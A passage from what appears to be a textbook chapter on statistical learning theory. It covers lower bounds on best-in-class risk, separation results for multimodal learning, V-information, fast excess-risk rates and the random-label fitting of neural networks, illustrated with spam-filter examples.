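The certificate fails when G is rich enough to fit the training data perfectly. The minimum training loss is then zero, and so is the lower limit. One might hope that a cleverer method would do better, but Müller and colleagues prove that this is often impossible. Suppose a class can fit any N examples from the distribution with zero loss. Then every method that is valid for all distributions returns a positive lower limit with probability at most

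δ + n²/(2N)

To see why, we can draw N examples from the original distribution and treat them as the whole population. The class fits all of them, so its best-in-class risk is zero, and a valid method must return zero on samples from this population with probability at least 1 − δ. A sample of n draws from the N examples looks exactly like n fresh draws from the original distribution unless it contains the same example twice, which happens with probability at most n²/(2N). With 1,000 examples and a class that can fit 10 million, a method with δ = 0.05 therefore gives a positive limit at most 10 per cent of the time. A method that ignored the data and returned infinity 5 per cent of the time would also be valid.

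When N lies between n and about n², the answer depends on the class. One example is the class of functions that take at most m different values, which includes regression trees with m leaves. If m is well below n²/2, the best function very probably takes the same value on two of the n inputs, so it takes at most n − 1 values on the sample. The reasoning is the same as in the birthday problem. If all n labels differ, no function with n − 1 values fits them exactly. The smallest training loss among such functions, multiplied by a constant, is then a positive lower limit on the best function's loss, even though the original class fits the sample perfectly.

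Linear models with unrestricted weights behave differently because they can fit d examples with d features. For normally distributed inputs, the probability of a positive limit is at most δ + ½√(n/(d − n − 1)). With 1,000 examples and about 101,000 features, this maximum is again 10 per cent at δ = 0.05. So we can often show that a simple family is inadequate, but if G is flexible enough to fit almost anything, a test set can only compare the trained members of G and F.

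### Why comparing upper bounds proves nothing

The class with the smaller upper limit on expected risk does not always give the better predictor. At 10,000 emails, the table of risks gives an upper limit of 0.50 for the trained W = 4 filter and 0.55 for the trained W = 8 filter. But the true expected risk could be as low as 0.42 for W = 4 and 0.39 for W = 8. If both filters are close to the best in their families, the W = 8 filter has the lower expected risk, despite its higher upper limit.

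At 40,000 emails, the range for W = 8 shrinks to 0.39–0.47, while the range for W = 1 is 0.55–0.56. The ranges no longer overlap, so W = 8 beats W = 1. This conclusion depends only on the upper end for W = 8 (0.47) and the lower end for W = 1 (0.55), so it would hold however high the upper end for W = 1 were.

Proving that one learned predictor beats another therefore requires a lower bound on the second predictor's risk. The lowest risk in that predictor's class is always such a bound, and the training-loss certificate estimates it.

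### More input modalities

Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, compare models trained on different sets of input modalities, such as text, video and audio. Let F_all be the class of models that can use every modality and F_part the class that can use only some. F_all contains F_part, because a model with access to every modality can ignore some of them. Each predictor consists of an encoder e, which turns the inputs into a shared list of numbers, and a task function h, which turns that list into a prediction. The theory assumes that F_all includes the predictor made from the true encoder e* and the true task function h*.

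They define the latent representation quality of an encoder as

η(e) = inf over h of R(h∘e) − R(h*∘e*)

This is the excess risk that remains when we keep the encoder and pick the best possible task function for it. Despite the name, lower values are better. Their Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

R(f̂_all) − R(f̂_part) ≤ η(ê_all) − η(ê_part) + 8L·Rad_n(F_all) + 4C/√n + 2C·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

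where ê_all and ê_part are the trained encoders and C is the largest possible loss. The complexity term has 8L where the best-in-class guarantee has 2L. The main reason is that the proof compares f̂_all with the best predictor built on the trained encoder. This predictor depends on the sample, so the proof needs a two-sided bound. For linear spam filters with W = 8, the last three terms fall below 0.16 only at about 714,000 emails.

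Theorem 1 has the right form for a separation result. Its proof bounds the risk of f̂_part from below, using the fact that f̂_part cannot do better than the best task function on its own encoder. If η(ê_part) exceeds η(ê_all) by more than the other terms, the model with more modalities has lower risk. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the difference is that large.

Their Theorem 2 is meant to help with this. For any set M of modalities, with probability at least 1 − δ,

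η(ê_M) ≤ R̂(f̂_M) − R̂(h*∘e*) + 4L·Rad_n(F_M) + 4L·Rad_n(F_all) + 6C·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

From this they derive the rule that more modalities should be used if the training loss falls by at least as much as the complexity term rises. This is a reasonable way to choose a class, and it resembles structural risk minimisation with two families. But it does not prove that η(ê_all) is lower than η(ê_part), because it compares two upper bounds. If Theorem 2 gives bounds of 0.10 with all modalities and 0.20 with some, the true values could still be 0.08 and 0.02.

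The paper proves that η(ê_all) ≤ η(ê_part) in one special case. The encoder and the task function are linear, the loss is the squared error, the smaller set lacks one modality, and the encoder has as many outputs as input features. The proof also assumes that the encoder trained on all modalities is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The right task function can undo such an encoder, so η(ê_all) is 0. Since η is never negative here, the inequality follows. The two sides are equal if the missing modality is useless, and the proposition does not quantify the difference. The paper leaves the general case open.

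The inequality η(ê_all) ≤ η(ê_part) can't hold for every sample without some further condition. Suppose the text is a single number x₁, the audio is an independent random number x₂, and the label is x₁ plus noise. Let the encoder produce only one number, a weighted sum of its inputs. An encoder trained on text alone loses nothing, so η(ê_part) = 0. An encoder trained on both will almost always give x₂ a small weight by chance, and no task function can remove x₂'s contribution from the encoder's output. With 100 examples, and a variance of 1 for both inputs and for the noise, η(ê_all) is about 0.01.

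If the missing modality matters, however, the separation condition settles the question for large samples. The best task function on ê_all does at least as well as f̂_all, and every predictor built on ê_part belongs to F_part. Therefore

η(ê_all) − η(ê_part) ≤ R(f̂_all) − inf over F_part of R(f)

The right side is negative exactly when f̂_all beats every member of F_part, and we already know how many examples guarantee that.

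### The experiments on modalities

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on IEMOCAP, a database of acted conversations with six emotion labels. They trained on 13,200 examples and tested on 3,410. A network using only text was 49.93 per cent accurate. The two networks that combined text with one other modality reached 51.08 and 53.03 per cent, and the network using text, video and audio reached 53.89 per cent.

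The three-modality network beat the trained text network, but this does not show that it beats every text network of the same form. If we treat 53.89 per cent as the accuracy of a single three-modality network, that network's error rate is at most 48.4 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence. The certificate works only if every text network has a training error above 49.6 per cent. The trained text network had a test error of 50.07 per cent, and training errors are usually lower than test errors, so the certificate would probably fail on a data set of this size.

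With only 0.1 per cent of the training data (13 examples), the order changed. The three-modality network reached 32.24 per cent, below the two-modality networks at 34.28 and 38.37 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the larger class. They describe the three-modality network as worse than a single modality, but text alone reached only 29.08 per cent.

The complexity explanation is doubtful. A second experiment trained an encoder for each modality separately, then fitted a classifier on top of all of them. With the same 13 examples, the three-modality network reached 40.87 per cent, ahead of the two-modality networks at 35.14 and 36.64 per cent. The architecture was the same, so the set of functions the network could represent had the same Rademacher complexity. The training procedure changed, and Theorem 1 leaves it out by assuming that training always finds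 the minimum.

They also ran a test on artificial data, where we can calculate the lower limit that is missing elsewhere. Each of four modalities consisted of 100 random numbers with variance 1, and the label was the sum of all 400. A predictor that uses only three modalities has no information about the sum of the other 100 numbers. That sum has a variance of 100, so the predictor's expected squared error is at least 100, however flexible it is. With two modalities the limit is 200, and with one it is 300. Their networks had errors of 103 with three modalities, 207 with two, 302 with one and 0 with all four. When the four modalities were copies of one another, one was enough for an error of 0.

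Other researchers have relied on Theorem 1 for more than it proves. In *Divert More Attention to Vision-Language Tracking*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added a language description of the target to a system that follows objects through video. They restate the theorem and write that it "proves that more modalities could potentially enhance the representation quality". But the inequality would also hold if the descriptions were random words, because its right side includes the unknown difference in η. The evidence that language helps comes from their experiments, in which the module that adds it raised the success score on a standard benchmark from 50.7 to 57.6 per cent.

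### A lower bound for every single-modality class

In *A Theory of Multimodal Learning*, Lu (2023) criticises the result of Huang and colleagues for not showing how large the difference in η can be and for fixing the class that the model with fewer modalities may use. A learner without the extra modality might do better with a different class, so Lu looks for a problem in which no class helps such a learner.

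In the example, x and y are two modalities and z is the label, with

y = θx and z = sin(1/y)

for some unknown θ between 0 and 1. A learner that sees x, y and z during training can compute θ = y/x from a single example. It then predicts z perfectly from x alone, so it needs the second modality only for training. A learner that sees only x and z has to find θ from the values of a sine wave that may oscillate extremely fast. Lu shows that for certain inputs x₁, x₂, ... and any pattern of plus and minus signs, some θ produces labels that are all within ½ of the pattern.

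The proof covers any class for the learner that receives only x, and any sample size n ≥ 2. It considers two cases, depending on how well the class can fit random noise.

- If the class is rich, let x take one of at least n³ values with equal probability. The sample reveals the labels of at most n of them, and θ can give the others any pattern of signs. Averaged over the possible values of θ, the expected error is at least ¼ whatever the learner does.
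- If the class is poor, then on some n inputs there is a pattern of signs that every member misses by more than 5/8 on average. Choose θ to match this pattern to within ½. Every member of the class then has a risk of at least 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8.

The rich case shows why an upper bound is not enough. High complexity weakens the guarantee for the class. Lu first compares learners by the heterogeneity gap, which adds a complexity term to the best-in-class risk, but a large gap alone would not prove a large error. Lu describes the next step as turning a "lower bound on upper bound" into a lower bound on the actual risk. This step depends on the labels that the sample does not reveal.

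The hard distribution depends on both the class and the sample size, so a learner facing one fixed distribution might still succeed with more data. The construction is also far from ordinary data, as Lu acknowledges. Even for ten examples, it uses 1,000 possible inputs and a θ of about 1/16¹⁰⁰⁰, and the slightest error in measuring y would make it useless.

### Usable information

A separation gap can also serve as a measure of how much an input tells a particular kind of predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a predictive family V. Each member outputs a probability distribution for the label Y, either after seeing the input X or without it. The family must allow optional ignorance, meaning that any distribution a member can output is also available as a constant prediction. They define

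H_V(Y|X) = inf over V of E[−ln f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over V of E[−ln f[∅](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where f[∅] is the prediction made without the input. The difference I_V is called V-information. The loss −ln f[x](y) is the logistic loss when there are two labels, so both quantities are best-in-class risks. V-information is therefore the separation gap between V and its members that ignore the input. Because of optional ignorance, it is never negative.

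Suppose half of all emails are spam, so the best constant prediction has a risk of 0.693. If the best filter in one family has a risk of 0.55 and the best in a larger family has a risk of 0.39, the emails contain 0.14 nats (about 0.21 bits) of usable information about whether they are spam for the first family and 0.30 nats (about 0.44 bits) for the second. If the family V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

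Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when we process the input. Encrypting an email does not change its mutual information with the spam label, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A linear filter learns almost nothing from the encrypted text, but decrypting the text makes the information usable again.

To estimate V-information, Xu and colleagues replace each infimum with the lowest training loss. If ln f[x](y) always lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate is off by at most

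4·Rad_n(V) + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

where Rad_n(V) is the complexity of the log-probabilities that V assigns, with an absolute value in its definition. Each infimum contributes 2·Rad_n(V), since its training estimate can be off by at most the largest deviation in the class.

They work out the bound for linear predictors with a normal distribution around the prediction, where V-information is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains. When the input and label vectors have length at most 1, V-information cannot exceed 0.5. With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the error bound is 0.43, which is almost useless, and with a million it is 0.043. (Their printed formula has a 1 where substituting into the general bound gives a 4. With the 1, the figure for 10,000 examples would be 0.35.)

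The estimate also tends to be too high for rich families. If labels are coin tosses and V can memorise them, the lowest training loss with the input is near 0 and the estimate is near 0.693, while the true V-information is 0. The earlier certificate is a safer way to show that an input is informative. With the constant predictions as G, it compares a lower bound on their best risk, computed from training loss, with an upper bound on the risk of one trained predictor, computed from a test set.

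Xu and colleagues used V-information to predict which genes regulate which others, from 660 measurements of 20 simulated genes. With third-degree polynomials as the family, it outperformed several standard estimators of mutual information. They also tested methods that remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from data by training features until a certain kind of predictor can no longer recover the attribute. On three data sets, predictors of a different kind often still could. The infimum of the risk over one family need not be a lower bound on the risk in another family that the first does not contain.

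*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same framework and also defines the information in a single example as the difference between the log-probabilities that the two best predictors assign to the correct label. This difference can be negative. If the constant prediction gives spam a probability of 0.5 and the filter gives a particular spam email a probability of 0.2 of being spam, that email carries −1.3 bits for this family, because the constant prediction was more accurate than the filter's.

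## Why is the true excess risk often much smaller than the bound?

With 10,000 emails and W = 1, the guarantee limits the excess risk of the spam filter to 0.047. Suppose the filter uses ten features and the log-odds of spam exactly equal a linear score in the class. Under classical large-sample theory, the expected excess risk is then near d/(2n), where d is the number of features. This gives 0.0005, about one-ninetieth of the limit.

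The proof can loosen the bound when it applies symmetrisation and contraction, and when it replaces the learned filter's generalisation gap with G, the largest gap in the class.

### Symmetrisation and contraction lose only constants

Symmetrisation also works in the other direction, as Koltchinskii (2006) explains in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*. Let h range over the loss functions of the class. Then

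½ E sup_h |(1/n) Σ_i σ_i (h(z_i) − E h)| ≤ E sup_f |R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ 2 E sup_h |(1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(z_i)|

The left side uses losses with their means subtracted, which lowers the complexity by at most sup |E h|/√n. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the complexity (with absolute values) is 0.10 on 10,000 emails, the expected largest deviation is between 0.045 and 0.20. For the earlier pair of filters with constant losses of 0 and 1, subtracting the means makes every loss 0, so the lower limit is 0, which is the true deviation.

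Contraction is similarly tight for the spam filter. When scores lie between −1 and 1, the slope of the logistic loss has an absolute value between 0.27 and 0.73. Applying the contraction lemma to the inverse of the loss shows that the complexity of the losses is at least 0.27 times that of the scores. Using L = 1 therefore overstates the complexity of the losses by a factor of at most 3.7.

### The learned filter is rarely the worst one

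Replacing the learned filter's gap with G can loosen the bound much more. The proof also bounds the gap of f̂ and the sampling error of f* separately, although both come from the same emails. If the two filters give similar scores, an unusual sample shifts their training losses by nearly the same amount, so the shifts nearly cancel when the filters are compared.

Suppose two filters each have a loss with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 emails, each filter's training loss has a standard error of 0.005. But if the two losses never differ by more than 0.02 on an email, the difference between the training losses has a standard error of at most 0.0002.

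This cancellation helps only if f̂ is close to f*. Two predictors can have almost the same risk and still disagree about every email, in which case no rate faster than 1/√n is possible.

### Two constant predictors and a nearly fair coin

Suppose a class contains two classifiers, one that marks every email as spam and one that marks none, and 50.5 per cent of emails are spam, independently of their content. The first classifier has an error rate of 0.495 and the second 0.505. Empirical risk minimisation picks the classifier that matches the more common label in the sample. Among 10,000 emails, the number of spam emails has a mean of 5,050 and a standard deviation of 50, so it picks the worse classifier about 16 per cent of the time. The error rates differ by 0.01, so the expected excess risk is about 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0016.

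No other rule does better in general. If the share of spam is equally likely to be 49.5 or 50.5 per cent, the best guess is the majority label in the sample, so every rule picks the less common label at least 16 per cent of the time in one of the two cases. For other sample sizes, the same argument with shares of ½ ± 1/(2√n) gives an excess risk of about 0.16/√n. The Rademacher bound on the expected excess risk is about 0.8/√n, which is five times larger but shrinks at the same rate.

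However, the hard case depends on n. If 60 per cent of emails are spam, the chance that most emails in a sample of 10,000 are not spam is below 10⁻⁸⁶. The Rademacher bound does not depend on the labels, so it is still 0.008.

### The Bernstein condition

What makes the 60 per cent case easier is how the variance of the difference in losses compares with the excess risk. The Bernstein condition requires a constant c such that for every f in the class

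E[(ℓ_f − ℓ_f*)²] ≤ c · [R(f) − R(f*)]

where ℓ_f is the loss of f on a random example. Suppose f has excess risk Δ. Its training loss exceeds that of f* by Δ on average, with a standard error of at most √(cΔ/n). For f to win by chance, the standard error must be comparable to Δ, so Δ can't be much larger than c/n. Without the condition, the standard error can stay near 1/√n however small Δ is.

In the coin example, the two classifiers disagree on every email, so the left side is 1. With 60 per cent spam, the excess risk is 0.2, so c = 5 and c/n = 0.0005 for 10,000 emails. With 50.5 per cent spam, the excess risk is 0.01, so c = 100 and c/n = 0.01, which is no better than 1/√n.

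*The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) explains the same effect with coins. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε from one that does so with probability ½ − ε. Telling probability ε from 2ε takes only about 1/ε tosses, because a coin that rarely lands heads has a small variance. For ε = 0.01, the two cases take about 10,000 and 100 tosses.

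A related condition, due to Mammen and Tsybakov, limits how many emails are close to a coin toss. Suppose the probability of spam is never between (1 − h)/2 and (1 + h)/2 for any email, and the best of all classifiers belongs to a class of VC dimension v. Arlot and Bartlett (2011), in *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning*, cite a bound on the expected excess error rate that is a constant times the smaller of

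v(1 + ln(nh²/v))/(nh) and √(v/n)

With v = 100, h = 0.5 and a million emails, the rate under the condition on the distribution is 0.0018, compared with 0.010 for √(v/n). Without any such condition, √(v/n) is the best possible rate, even when the class contains the best of all classifiers.

### Squared loss on a convex class

For some losses, the Bernstein condition follows from the shape of the class. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. For the squared loss,

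(f − y)² − (f* − y)² = (f − f*)² + 2(f − f*)(f* − y)

The last term has a non-negative expected value. If it were negative, a small step from f* towards f would stay inside the class and lower the risk, which is impossible because f* already has the lowest risk in the class. So E[(f − f*)²] is at most the excess risk of f. If no prediction differs from its label by more than 1, the loss changes by at most 2 per unit of prediction, so the Bernstein condition holds with c = 4 for every distribution.

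Making the class convex greatly reduces the excess risk in the coin example. Let the label be 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, and let the class contain only the constants 0 and 1. Squared loss then counts mistakes, so the expected excess risk is still 0.0016 when each of 10,000 emails has a 50.5 per cent chance of being spam. If the class also contains every constant in between, it is convex and the empirical risk minimiser is the sample average. The expected excess risk is then the variance of that average, 0.000025. The best-in-class risk also falls, from 0.495 to 0.25.

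Adding the weighted averages to the class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, so with L = 2 the bound on the expected excess risk is 0.016 for both classes.

The logistic loss also satisfies the condition on a convex class if the scores are bounded, because it curves upwards. The same argument gives c of about 5.4 for the W = 1 spam filters, but about 44,000 for W = 10, because the logistic loss is almost straight at scores near 10. A fast rate with a constant this large is of little use until n is very large.

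### Linear regression

Suppose we use d features to predict how many minutes a reader spends on an email, and the true answer is a linear function of the features plus independent noise with variance σ² (unrelated to the signs σ_i). Least squares fits some of this noise. The n noise values point in a random direction in n-dimensional space, and linear functions can follow only d of the n dimensions, so the fitted values pick up noise with a total squared length of σ²d on average. Divided by n emails, the expected excess risk is

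σ²d/n

The excess risk is exactly σ²d/n for new labels on the same emails. On fresh emails with normally distributed features, the denominator becomes n − d − 1. For d = 10, σ² = 1 and n = 10,000, the excess risk is about 0.001 in both cases.

With n = 10,000 samples, 1/√n is 0.01 before any constants are included. If each of the 10 features has variance 1 and the weight vectors have length at most 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most √(10/10,000) = 0.032. Even with a Lipschitz constant of L = 2, which is too small for a squared loss with unbounded noise, the complexity term is 0.126, over a hundred times the true excess risk.

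### Local Rademacher complexity

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2004), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, and Koltchinskii obtain fast rates from Rademacher complexity by replacing the whole class F with its members near f*. Let F_r be the set of predictors in F with E[(f − f*)²] ≤ r. Their excess losses have small variance, and F_r is less complex than F.

Nobody knows f*, but the argument can start from the whole class and shrink it in steps, as Koltchinskii describes. A bound on the excess risk of f̂ also limits its distance from f*, by the Bernstein condition. So f̂ lies in a smaller set, which has a lower complexity and gives a better bound. The process ends at a radius that reproduces itself. Ignoring constants and the confidence term, this is the solution of

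Rad_n(F_r) = r

The solution is called the fixed point. For linear functions of d features, we can choose coordinates in which the features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1. The average squared length of an input is then d, and f − f* has a weight vector of length at most √r. Subtracting f* from every member does not change the complexity, so the formula for linear filters gives

Rad_n(F_r) ≤ √r · √(d/n) = √(rd/n)

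Setting √(rd/n) = r gives r = d/n, the same rate as for linear regression. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, repeatedly replacing r with √(rd/n), starting from r = 1, gives 0.032, 0.0056, 0.0024, 0.0015, 0.0012, and so on, converging to 0.001. The first step corresponds to the global bound.

The constants in the theorem are large. For the squared loss with predictions within 1 of their labels, the general result of Bartlett and colleagues limits the excess risk of these linear functions, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

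705 d/n + 49 ln(1/δ)/n

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the local bound is 0.72, while the global bound is 0.15 if predictions have a mean square of at most 1. The local bound is smaller only above about 220,000 examples. At ten million examples, it is 0.0007 and the global bound is 0.005. Bartlett and colleagues attribute the constant 705 to how their proof handles the class, and expect a more careful argument to give a much smaller one.

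They also prove a version that we can compute from the sample, which centres the small set on f̂ instead of f*. For kernel functions with norm at most 1 and K(x, x) ≤ 1, it uses the eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ... of the matrix with entries K(x_i, x_j)/n. The bound is of the order of the smallest value, over k, of

k/n + √((1/n) Σ_{i>k} λ_i)

Directions in which the data vary little therefore add little to the bound, even if there are infinitely many of them. If λ_i = 2⁻ⁱ and n = 10,000, the expression is 0.010 at k = 0, which corresponds to the global rate, and 0.0013 at k = 10.

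Bounds based on local complexity can still be too pessimistic. If exactly half of all emails are spam and the class contains only the two constant classifiers, both have the same risk, so the excess risk is always 0. But the set of near-optimal classifiers always contains both, so it never shrinks. Koltchinskii notes that the bound is no longer tight when the risk has several minimisers, and develops finer measures for such cases.

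Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan avoided the fixed point in 2015 by subtracting a penalty inside the supremum. Their offset Rademacher complexity is

E sup_f (1/n) Σ_i [σ_i f(x_i) − a f(x_i)²]

for some constant a > 0, where f stands for the difference between a predictor and a reference predictor. A function far from the reference pays a penalty that outweighs its ability to fit the signs. For d linearly independent features, maximising over the weights gives exactly d/(4an). Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, also recover the best known rates for empirical risk minimisation without localising. Their analysis keeps the Bernstein condition almost entirely separate from the complexity of the class.

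### Do fast rates survive the choice of a family?

With 10,000 examples, structural risk minimisation adds a selection term of 0.010 to the third family's penalty. This is ten times the excess risk of 0.001 in the regression example, so choosing a family this way would cancel the gain from a fast rate.

This can be avoided when the families are nested. Peter Bartlett's *Fast Rates for Estimation Error and Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection* (2008) proves that if the penalty is a tight bound on the excess risk, the selected predictor's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most the approximation error plus a constant times the penalty, for the family that minimizes this sum. This holds even though the error in the training loss as an estimate of the risk is much larger than the penalty.

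Cancellation also helps when choosing between model families. Let f*_1 and f*_2 be the best members of F_1 and F_2, with F_1 inside F_2. Since f*_1 also belongs to F_2, the Bernstein condition in F_2 limits the variance of the difference between their losses to c times the difference between their risks. If the risks are far apart, the sample shows which is lower. If they are close, the two predictors have nearly the same loss on most examples, so choosing the wrong family adds little risk.

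Arlot and Bartlett prove a stronger result for penalties that we can estimate from the data using local Rademacher complexity. Each family may have its own version of the margin condition, we don't need to know the constants, and no family has to contain the best of all predictors.

Their second theorem shows that this fails without nesting. There are two fixed classifiers such that, for every sample size and every selection rule, even a randomized one, there is a distribution under which, with at least constant probability, the rule's excess risk exceeds the fast-rate target by a factor of order √n/ln n. This distribution changes with the sample size, as the share of spam did in the coin example. For two classifiers and one fixed distribution, picking the one with fewer training errors works once the sample is large enough.

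### Exact and non-exact comparisons

The best-in-class guarantee is an exact oracle inequality, since the best-in-class risk appears in it with a factor of 1. A non-exact oracle inequality has the form

R(f̂) ≤ (1 + ε) inf R(f) + r_n

for some ε > 0. Lecué and Mendelson (2012), in *General Nonexact Oracle Inequalities for Classes with a Subexponential Envelope*, show how much the factor matters. For N bounded predictors and the squared loss, empirical risk minimisation satisfies a non-exact inequality with r_n of order ln N/(εn). For some classes of this kind, it cannot satisfy an exact one with r_n below the order of √(ln N/n).

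The non-exact rate needs no Bernstein condition on the differences in loss, only a bound on the mean square of each loss in terms of its mean, which holds automatically for losses between 0 and 1. But because of the factor 1 + ε, the bound on the excess includes ε times the best risk, which does not shrink as the sample grows. If the best risk is 0.25 and ε = 0.1, this term is 0.025. If we choose ε to minimize the right side, the bound on the excess is about 2√(inf R(f) · ln N/n), ignoring constants. With N = 1,000 predictors and n = 10,000 examples, this is 0.026 for a best risk of 0.25 and 0.005 for a best risk of 0.01.

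A non-exact inequality can still prove that a learned predictor beats every model in a smaller class if the best risks of the two classes are far enough apart. In the risk table for spam filters, the best filter with W = 8 has a risk of 0.39. With ε = 0.1, the learned filter's risk is at most 1.1 × 0.39 + r_n = 0.429 + r_n, which is below the 0.55 of the best W = 1 filter once r_n is below 0.121. The inequality cannot show that the learned filter beats the best W = 4 filter, whose risk is 0.42, because the bound is at least 0.429 even when r_n is zero.

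For a finite class with the squared loss, the slow exact rate comes from empirical risk minimisation, and other algorithms can avoid it. Jean-Yves Audibert's star algorithm first finds f̂, then minimises the training loss again over all weighted averages of f̂ and one other member of the class. Its excess risk is of order ln N/n for every finite class of bounded predictors. In the coin example with the constants 0 and 1, it returns the sample average, which has a lower risk than either constant.

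### Learning without uniform convergence

For classification and regression, a problem is learnable with a rate that holds for all distributions exactly when uniform convergence holds. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2010) shows that this equivalence fails in general when the loss may be any bounded function of a candidate and an example. In a simple case noted earlier by Vapnik, we start with an arbitrarily complex class and add one candidate with a lower loss than all others on every example. Empirical risk minimisation always picks this candidate and has zero excess risk, however far the other candidates' training losses are from their risks.

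The standard case of practical interest is stochastic convex optimisation. The learner chooses a vector w of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and each example gives a convex loss in w with slope at most 1. Training a linear filter with the logistic loss is a special case in which the loss depends on w only through a single score, so contraction gives a bound that does not depend on d. A general convex loss need not have this structure.

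Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructs a problem in which empirical risk minimisation can fail. It uses a set of at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most ½. Each example contains a random half of these vectors, and the loss of w on it is the larger of ½ and w's largest inner product with a vector in the example. A unit vector from the set therefore has a loss of 1 on the examples that contain it and ½ on the others, so its risk is ¾. The zero vector always has a loss of ½, the lowest possible.

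With n ≤ d/6 examples, each vector is missing from all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are at least 2ⁿ vectors, so the probability that at least one is missing from all the examples is above one half. Such a vector has a training loss of ½, which ties for the minimum, but its excess risk is ¼. A learner that returns this minimiser therefore has an excess risk of ¼ even with 10,000 examples when d = 60,000. Stochastic gradient descent, which takes one small step per example and averages the results, has an excess risk of order 1/√n in any dimension, or about 0.01 with 10,000 examples.

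Carmon and colleagues proved that fewer examples are needed for every empirical risk minimiser to succeed than for uniform convergence. For each example, they measure how far the loss at w lies above the tangent to the loss at the best vector w*. This gap is never negative, and its mean is small when the excess risk is small, so its variance is small too. The remaining error comes from the slope at w*, which takes about 1/ε² examples to estimate. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (2026) gives the rates side by side. The table leaves out constants and confidence terms.

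| Goal: excess risk or deviation ε | Order of examples needed | d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 10,000,000 |
| Every empirical risk minimiser | d/ε + 1/ε² | 110,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

In Feldman's construction, the zero vector is also an empirical risk minimiser, so a learner could still hope to pick a good one. Burla and Livni (2026) rule this out in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For every n, they construct a problem in 6n dimensions where, with probability at least one half, the minimiser is unique, and both it and every vector whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum have constant excess risk. This answers a question Feldman left open, since the earlier example of a unique bad minimiser needed a dimension exponential in n.

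Stopping short of the minimum training loss always adds to the bound for f̂, but here it makes learning possible. Minimizing the training loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ of order 1/√n, achieves an excess risk of order 1/√n on every such problem. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.01, the resulting training loss can be up to 0.005 above the minimum, while the harmful region in the construction has a width of order 0.000001. Gradient descent on the whole training set behaves similarly. It is safe with n² steps of size n^(−3/2), where the product of step size and number of steps is √n, or 100 for 10,000 examples. When that product reaches the order of n^(3/2), or a million, gradient descent overfits on some problems.

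The added term works because it makes the solution stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the loss of the learned vector only slightly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, in their general setting, a problem is learnable if and only if some stable rule exists whose training loss approaches the minimum as n grows. This holds even if the training losses of other candidates never come close to their risks.

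## Why does the bound say so little about large neural networks?

For large neural networks, the bound is usually vacuous at any realistic sample size because these networks can fit random labels. For linear spam filters, the bound is loose but becomes informative with enough emails.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Training still succeeded and took longer only by a small constant factor. The table shows the runs without weight decay or random cropping of the images. Inception and Alexnet are convolutional networks, and the other two are plain networks with hidden layers of 512 neurons.

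| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks also fitted images made of random noise. When only some of the labels were random, they still fitted the training set perfectly, but the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels.

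That large networks can represent such functions is easy to prove. Take a network with one hidden layer and n neurons,

f(x) = Σ_j w_j max(0, a·x − b_j)

We choose the vector a so that the n numbers a·x_i all differ, and sort the images by this number. We then place the threshold b_1 below the first number, b_2 between the first and the second, and so on. Only the first neuron is active on the first image, so we can choose w_1 to match the first label. Only the first two neurons are active on the second image, so we can choose w_2 to match the second label without changing the output on the first image. Repeating this for each image fits any n labels with 2n + d parameters, where d is the number of input features. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, and every network in the table has more than a million.

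Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random signs on average. By the theorem on estimating it from a single draw, a class that perfectly fits one draw of 50,000 signs has a complexity of at least 0.988, with 95 per cent confidence. Zhang and colleagues used ten labels instead of two, but they expect the same behaviour with two, and so a complexity of about 1. The bound on the error rate is then vacuous, as it was for the memorising classifier.

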